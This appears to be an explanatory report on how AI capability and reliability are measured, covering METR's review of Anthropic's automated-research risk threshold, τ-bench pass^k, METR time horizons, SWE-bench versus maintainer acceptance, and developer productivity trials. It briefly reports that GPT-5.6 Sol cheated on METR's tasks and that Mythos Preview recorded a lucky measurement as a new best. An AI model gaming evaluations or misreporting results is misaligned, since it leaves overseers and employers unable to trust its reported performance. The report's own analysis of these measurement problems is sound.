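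METR also doubted that people could answer the question accurately, however many options they had. Its own trial of software developers had made it skeptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that people who hadn't used a model for long could judge the most it might achieve with better tools. On the chip task, for example, a better scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score, and the survey asked people to predict the combined effect of three months of such improvements.

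METR classed the sample size of 16 as a minor issue. A larger sample wouldn't have helped much if every answer was still "<50%", but METR did ask for one next time, along with a better description of how long people had used the model.

It also described the survey's wording as a minor issue. The title mentioned ASL-4, and staff read in an opening statement that their answers were one of the main inputs to ruling that level in or out. The table containing the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which gives a reader a fair idea of the answer the company expects.

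Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR thought this could bias the results, since it may be harder to tell a colleague that a model is dangerous than to select an option on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of these conversations. Some respondents may well have misunderstood the question. But if so, some of the other 11 probably had too, and Anthropic could have found out by following up with everyone.

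In the first version of its review, METR also made the significant complaint that Anthropic had miscounted the missing answer as a "no". A minor complaint was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the February report left out that word, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both errors and dropped the complaints from the updated version.

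The most important criticism was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people choose the direction of the research. Progress could then become much faster even though people still had jobs. Anthropic came to look more like this over the summer. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

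METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

METR could use that evidence because the model it was reviewing had already been out for months. A developer has to decide on safeguards before release, or before its own staff start using the model. If it never releases the model, it may have no public experience to draw on.

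### Anthropic's case on speed

By the time METR published its criticisms, Anthropic had begun to measure acceleration separately. In the Mythos Preview system card, it combined many benchmarks into a single score for each model and tracked how quickly the scores rose. They rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two.

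Anthropic argued that AI hadn't caused this. It interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify and found that these people had made them without much help from AI. It considered the details too sensitive to publish but showed more of them to outside reviewers. The company also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic admitted that checking only the positive claims could bias this finding.

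It also pointed out that Mythos Preview couldn't have caused the faster progress that led up to it, and that any AI contribution must have come from earlier models. This is correct, but it shows a weakness of any rule that waits for faster progress to appear in the scores, because by then the model responsible has been helping researchers for months. The July version of the threshold addresses this by including expected progress.

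The argument that progress speeds up less than staff productivity does is harder to assess. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, which implies a gain of about 40-fold.

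Cotra's simple model gives a much lower figure. AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Cotra estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra also assumes that the rate of algorithmic improvement depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so making researchers four times as fast only doubles it. To reach the required rate, researchers would have to work about six to nine times as fast.

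On these assumptions, a fourfold gain would make overall progress roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Cotra's model therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview hadn't doubled the pace. It also implies the threshold was much closer than the company thought, though Anthropic did say it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### From "not yet" to "met"

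Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. One was Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a configuration of the same model as Fable 5, the best performer on the take-home test. Another was a stronger model called Model 2. Anthropic didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

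The staff's answers had become harder to dismiss. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, substantial numbers of engineers said that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic still believed that no model could substitute for its whole research staff. Its new test, CoBench, requires a model to find the underlying cause of problems that people at the company had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%.

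CoBench at least distinguishes Model 2 from its predecessors, and it uses real work. But Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so Model 2's score of 62.8% understates the share of the company's past problems it could diagnose. The test also starts after someone has recognized a problem.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that AI made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain, unpublished version of Anthropic's report. In that version, Anthropic's best estimate of the speedup was just below two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's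 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR responded to the August report in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

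On the same day, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews with researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in October, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on AI's share.

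By then, staff were reporting in informal Slack emoji polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. That would be enough to double progress in Cotra's model, but it is far below the 40-fold gain implied by Anthropic's earlier calculation. METR's finding therefore favors Cotra's lower figure, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but stressed that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

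Cotra, writing the day after METR's release, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That week the company had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

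If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so, which would be a false fail. That error would be much more harmful than declaring the threshold met too early. If the company had done that in July, it would have spent money and effort on safeguards that it was going to need by November anyway. With a late declaration, the models keep helping to build their successors before the safeguards are ready. The company also has less time than it seems, because at twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight used to.

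Mowshowitz lists the work Anthropic planned to finish by the time it reached the threshold, including much stronger security against theft and complete records of its AI development that AI could search for signs of trouble. In August he judged that the company was not close to finishing all of it. However, Anthropic had set the threshold to give early warning of much more extreme acceleration. If METR is right that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, a delay of a few months was acceptable this time.

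## Repeated trials: how often an AI succeeds at the same task twice

An employer who tries an AI on each task only once can mistake luck for ability. Agents are partly random, so the same request can lead to different steps and a different outcome the next time, and a single attempt doesn't show how often the outcome changes. Mythos Preview made a similar mistake when it recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

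### A test with a simulated customer

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, to test how consistently an AI agent succeeds at the same task. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer and chats with the agent, which has a policy document to follow and tools for looking up and changing database records. Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions, which the agent can't see, so that the policy allows only one correct outcome.

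In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If forced to choose, Davis is instructed to take whichever option saves more money and to ask for both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and gives both amounts correctly. Nobody has to judge the conversation, so the test is easy to repeat. However, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would also pass, even though this breaks the shop's policy.

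Yao and colleagues ran each task several times and introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Researchers who test AI on programming already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

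pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily tell good results from bad ones and keep the best. Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every job candidate relied on this kind of selection. A customer service agent usually gets one attempt per customer, and a wrong refund goes out before anyone can compare it with a better result.

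In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, was about 25% on the shop tasks. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have managed this only 2% of the time, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

The airline score was probably too low. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answers in the answer key. When the researchers left out the faulty tasks, the models they tested scored significantly better.

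Newer models have nearly mastered the shop tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* in August 2026, with 91.9%. A successor, τ²-bench, includes phone and internet support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Opus 4.6 passed 99.3% of these, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, and 30 models averaged 78.6%. On the newer τ³-bench, the best of the four models listed in LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* in June 2026 scored 72.9%.

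These leaderboards rank models by average pass rate, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. With a pass rate of 91.9%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51% to 92%, depending on how the failures are spread across the tasks.

### Two systems with the same pass rate

Suppose two AI systems each get 90% of a firm's customer requests right. The erratic system has a 90% chance of getting any given request right. The steady system always gets the same 90% of requests right and always fails on the other 10%.

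| Attempts at the same request | Erratic: all succeed | Steady: all succeed | Erratic: at least one succeeds | Steady: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | over 99.99% | 90% |

On an average day with 1,000 requests, both systems get 100 wrong. A firm therefore can't use pass^8 to predict how many errors it will see, but pass^8 can help it work out what to do about them. The steady system might always get refunds wrong when a customer has paid with two cards. Once staff notice this, they can send those requests to a person and safely leave the other 90% to the AI. The erratic system's errors follow no such pattern, so somebody would have to check every reply.

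The erratic system is better when results are easy to check. If a program it writes fails its tests, it can try again and will succeed nine times out of ten, whereas the steady system will fail again. The steady system also loses its advantage if its failures share no feature that staff could recognize in advance, because knowing that it fails on one odd request doesn't help them predict whether it will fail on a different one.

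Running each task twice is enough to tell these two systems apart. In a trial of 50 tasks, the erratic system would succeed once and fail once on about nine, and the steady system on none.

### What 20 successes out of 20 can prove

An AI that passes all 20 tasks in a trial could still have a true failure rate of about 14%. A system with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 20 tasks in a row, so the trial rules out only higher failure rates with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of successes gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 15% here. An employer would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

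Perfect scores in small trials are also fairly common. A system that fails 10% of the time will pass 20 tasks in a row in about one trial out of eight. If eight teams at a company each ran such a trial, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 65%, and managers would be most likely to hear about that result.

The 14% figure applies only if the employer drew 20 different tasks at random from the work the AI would do. Repeating a task doesn't make the sample any larger. Suppose a manager picks five requests at random and runs each one four times. The steady system has a 59% chance of passing all 20 attempts, because it passes as long as none of the five requests comes from the 10% it fails. With 20 different requests, its chance would be 12%. Estimating how often the AI fails therefore takes different tasks, though an employer still needs repeated runs to learn whether it fails on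 the same ones each time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, measures the fall in an AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

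A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures, with 95% confidence intervals, from the data file behind METR's page.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
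| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, or about a day and a half of work. An employer who needs it to succeed four times out of five would have to keep to tasks that take a person about 70 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, is nearly twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Opus 4.6 may therefore be the worse choice for work that needs to be right most of the time, though the wide intervals around these estimates make the comparison uncertain.

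Even 80% is too low for most work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 99% horizon at about 19 seconds. That estimate is too unreliable to take literally, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to which work can be left unsupervised.

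METR's repeated runs also show that real systems fall between the erratic system and the steady one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding every time may overstate its reliability, because a system with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs about half the time.

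METR's older set of tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. According to Metavert, only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally. Another is that METR had to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take people.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still as large as in the table, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of four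 to ten hours.

Progress this fast can exceed even a generous forecast. In January 2026, Cotra deliberately forecast above the long-run trend, with a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year.

### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of the work in most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

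The November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Six models, including the two strongest, tried real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

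*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizon implied by METR's chart was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from a separate index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the estimates. But even if the gap were a quarter as large, what looked like a full workday of dependable work would be about an hour.

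A task's length can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

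Metavert reports that METR couldn't give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An employer who checked only whether the final output passed would, in effect, be using the highest figure.

### Is reliability rising as fast as ability?

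Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times, with adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

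Researchers combined the results into 12 measures and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, even though the models had become substantially more accurate. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

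The results on confidence matter most for dividing work between AI and staff. An erratic system would be much easier to use if it could flag its own bad answers, because the firm could send those to a person. Newer models estimate their overall accuracy better than older ones did, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers are wrong.

The overall score makes progress look slower than an employer would find it. For each task, the researchers measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A weak model that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The overall score also penalizes agents for taking different steps to the same correct result, which most customers wouldn't mind.

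The headline result also leaves out safety, one of the clearest improvements, where the newest models broke the rules much less often. Rabanser and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, because an average could hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic.

METR's figures are more encouraging. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a task of any fixed length becomes safer to hand over with each generation. On METR's fitted curves, Opus 4.5 had a 20% chance of failing a task that takes a person 49 minutes, while the early version of Mythos Preview, which METR measured less than six months later, had about an 8% chance. This is consistent with the Princeton results, because total failures can fall quickly while the remaining ones stay just as hard to predict.

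One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection has more force on narrow work. If Opus 4.6 passes 99.3% of the τ²-bench support tasks, its pass^8 must be at least 94%, however its failures are distributed. But few employers have work as tidy as those tasks, and for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, reliability still determines whether it can work alone or is only useful as an assistant.

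### People are inconsistent too

Employees also handle identical cases differently, so an AI may look bad only because nobody has tested the staff as strictly. Someone who gets each request right 95% of the time will get eight in a row right only 66% of the time. If an AI's errors are random, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts to reach a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding eight times out of eight) of 90%. Many good teams would fail that test, and an employer who required it could reject an AI that was better than its staff.

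METR's own data partly support this objection. According to a review of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, but METR used only the successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failed attempts would raise the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the rate at which they double hardly changed.

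A fair comparison requires giving staff the same tasks more than once, without telling them which are repeats. Even if the AI and the staff are equally consistent, their errors can have different effects. Ten employees are unlikely to misunderstand a refund rule in the same way, and one may correct another. A model that misunderstands the rule will get it wrong for every customer until somebody notices. The firm can then correct the model's instructions once instead of retraining ten people, but it must rerun the test, because rewording the instructions can change how the model handles other requests.

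## Coding agents: tests passed, code accepted and time saved

Repeating a test shows how often an AI passes it, but work that passes may still be unusable. Researchers have studied this most closely in software development, where they have measured whether AI-written code passes automated tests, whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and whether it saves time. The results differ widely. In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of the problems on a leading coding benchmark, yet experienced developers in a trial that spring took longer to finish their work when they used AI.

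### How SWE-bench scores a patch

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source projects. Each problem began as an issue, usually a bug report or feature request. The known solution to each is a patch (a set of code changes) that a developer wrote and the project accepted. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

According to Epoch AI, the model receives the project's code as it stood before the human fix, along with the description of the issue, and writes its own patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the patch solves the problem. The Pass-to-Pass tests, which passed both before and after, check whether the patch breaks something that used to work. A patch has to pass both sets to count.

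This setup is realistic, and nobody has to judge the code. But the tests catch only the faults that somebody wrote a test for. A patch can pass and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or break a feature that no test covers.

OpenAI points out that the tests can also reject correct solutions, because developers write them to check one particular change. For example, a patch might fix the bug but fail because its error message is worded differently from the developer's.

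Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for such faults. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems were still flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A contaminated test can't show how a model would do on new work. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found flaws in that too.

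OpenAI notes that scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A manager who had dismissed coding agents because of the lower score would have been badly out of date within a year. But the higher score doesn't mean that AI can take over 80% of a team's programming tasks, partly because the team's reviewers are stricter than the tests.

### Would the project accept the code?

METR (2026) measured how much stricter human reviewers are than automated tests. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the automated tests, and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025.

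The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them, so reviewers evidently disagree a lot about what is good enough. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate any patch writer could expect, and gave a model a score of 50% if the maintainers would have merged 34% of its patches.

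Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because 47 patches are too few to estimate the human figure precisely. If the true figure were between 54% and 80%, the adjusted acceptance rate for passing patches would be between about 40% and 60%.

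METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches were poorly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke other code, and some didn't properly solve the problem, even though they had passed tests meant to check that. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches that passed were then rejected for poor code quality alone. That is progress, because a wrong patch may reach customers, while a badly written one gives a colleague more to comment on in review.

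METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The AI scores were still only about half as high as the tests implied, so the maintainers weren't only objecting to missing finishing touches.

The main objection is that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR accepts this, and says that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. One round of feedback might have made a large share of the rejected patches acceptable, so the results don't show that AI can't write acceptable code. But a firm that hopes to manage with fewer engineers would still need one to find the faults and write the feedback.

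METR's review process was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognized the old human patches. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI's patches easier to accept. The sample covers only three projects, and the models are now old. The gap probably persists, though, since even the newest models fell short in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI.

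When employers use automatically scored tests to make staffing decisions, the tests leave out qualities that colleagues check before they use the work, and the effect can be large. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though both estimates are rough.

### Rejected code can still save time

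An acceptance rate of 50% sounds poor, but whether AI saves time at that rate depends on how long it takes to use it and check the result. Suppose a developer needs W minutes to write a patch by hand and c minutes to instruct the AI and check its patch. A share *a* of the AI's patches are acceptable, and the developer writes the rest by hand. The average time per patch is then

c + (1 − a)W

and AI saves time only if c is less than aW. For a patch that takes two hours by hand, with half of the AI's attempts acceptable, the break-even point is 60 minutes. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes, the average falls from 120 minutes to 90. If they take 80 minutes, it rises to 140.

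This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a failed attempt often contains something useful. It also leaves out the time a colleague spends reviewing the patch afterwards. But it shows why a firm has to measure the hours saved and can't infer them from a benchmark score, or even from an acceptance rate.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial conducted for METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences but treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences.

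Each developer listed tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the draw, they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more pieces.

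Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. On average, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. They also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, so a manager who measured productivity by the amount of code would have seen a large gain.

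Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew the code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. This analysis is tentative because the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

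The trial was also too small to estimate the slowdown precisely. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI didn't provide the expected gain than that it made people a fifth slower. The projects were also unusual, since they averaged more than a million lines of code and had very high standards. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is therefore more relevant to a bank whose long-serving staff maintain a 15-year-old payment system than to a start-up.

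Another objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued that they have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and noted that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. In the study, developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though learning to use AI well may take longer than that.

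The objection that the tools were early is correct. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to change the result, and the trial is now evidence about the tools of early 2025. A firm that still cited it in late 2026 as a reason to keep AI from its engineers would risk a false fail.

### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR used the same method but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

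| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than it measured, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the trial.

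Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning and wrote, "I really like using AI!" Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another never finished any of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

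Holding back a few tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the measured saving will be 5%. With the long task included, the total falls by half, from 38 hours to about 19. That might overstate the benefit, though, because the developer might not have thought the long task worth doing without AI.

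It was also hard to tell how long each task took, because developers who use agents often work on something else while the agent is running. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR's position was that recent models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

The second trial's difficulties are weak evidence that AI had become more useful. People don't usually turn down paid work on projects they chose just to keep using a tool that slows them down. But they might if the tool made the work more pleasant, and the lower pay probably also put some people off.

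### Feeling faster

The developers in the first trial could generally tell which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and even after finishing all the work, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

This mistake is easy to make because developers don't do the same task twice, once with AI and once without. They have to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken otherwise. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and people may naturally remember easier work as quicker. Employees who say that AI has doubled their speed may therefore be sincere but wrong.

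The result is one reason METR gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of its researchers. It is also a reason for caution about a larger survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. The median estimate among the 349 technical workers who responded was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

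A large speed-up can add little value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. A firm that multiplies such time savings by its wage bill will overestimate how many people it can do without.

Some of the highest estimates in the survey look wrong. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could find public examples of work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected because of it. The survey also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR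 emailed replied.

Users' impressions still contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data and estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, and 12% faster when developers had predicted that AI would make them much quicker. Such predictions may therefore help a team decide which work to give to AI first, but they are a poor guide to how much time AI will save, and so to how many people the team needs.

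### Late 2026: more code, but how much more software?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a comparison with developers who have no AI is harder to arrange and less relevant. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR instead randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

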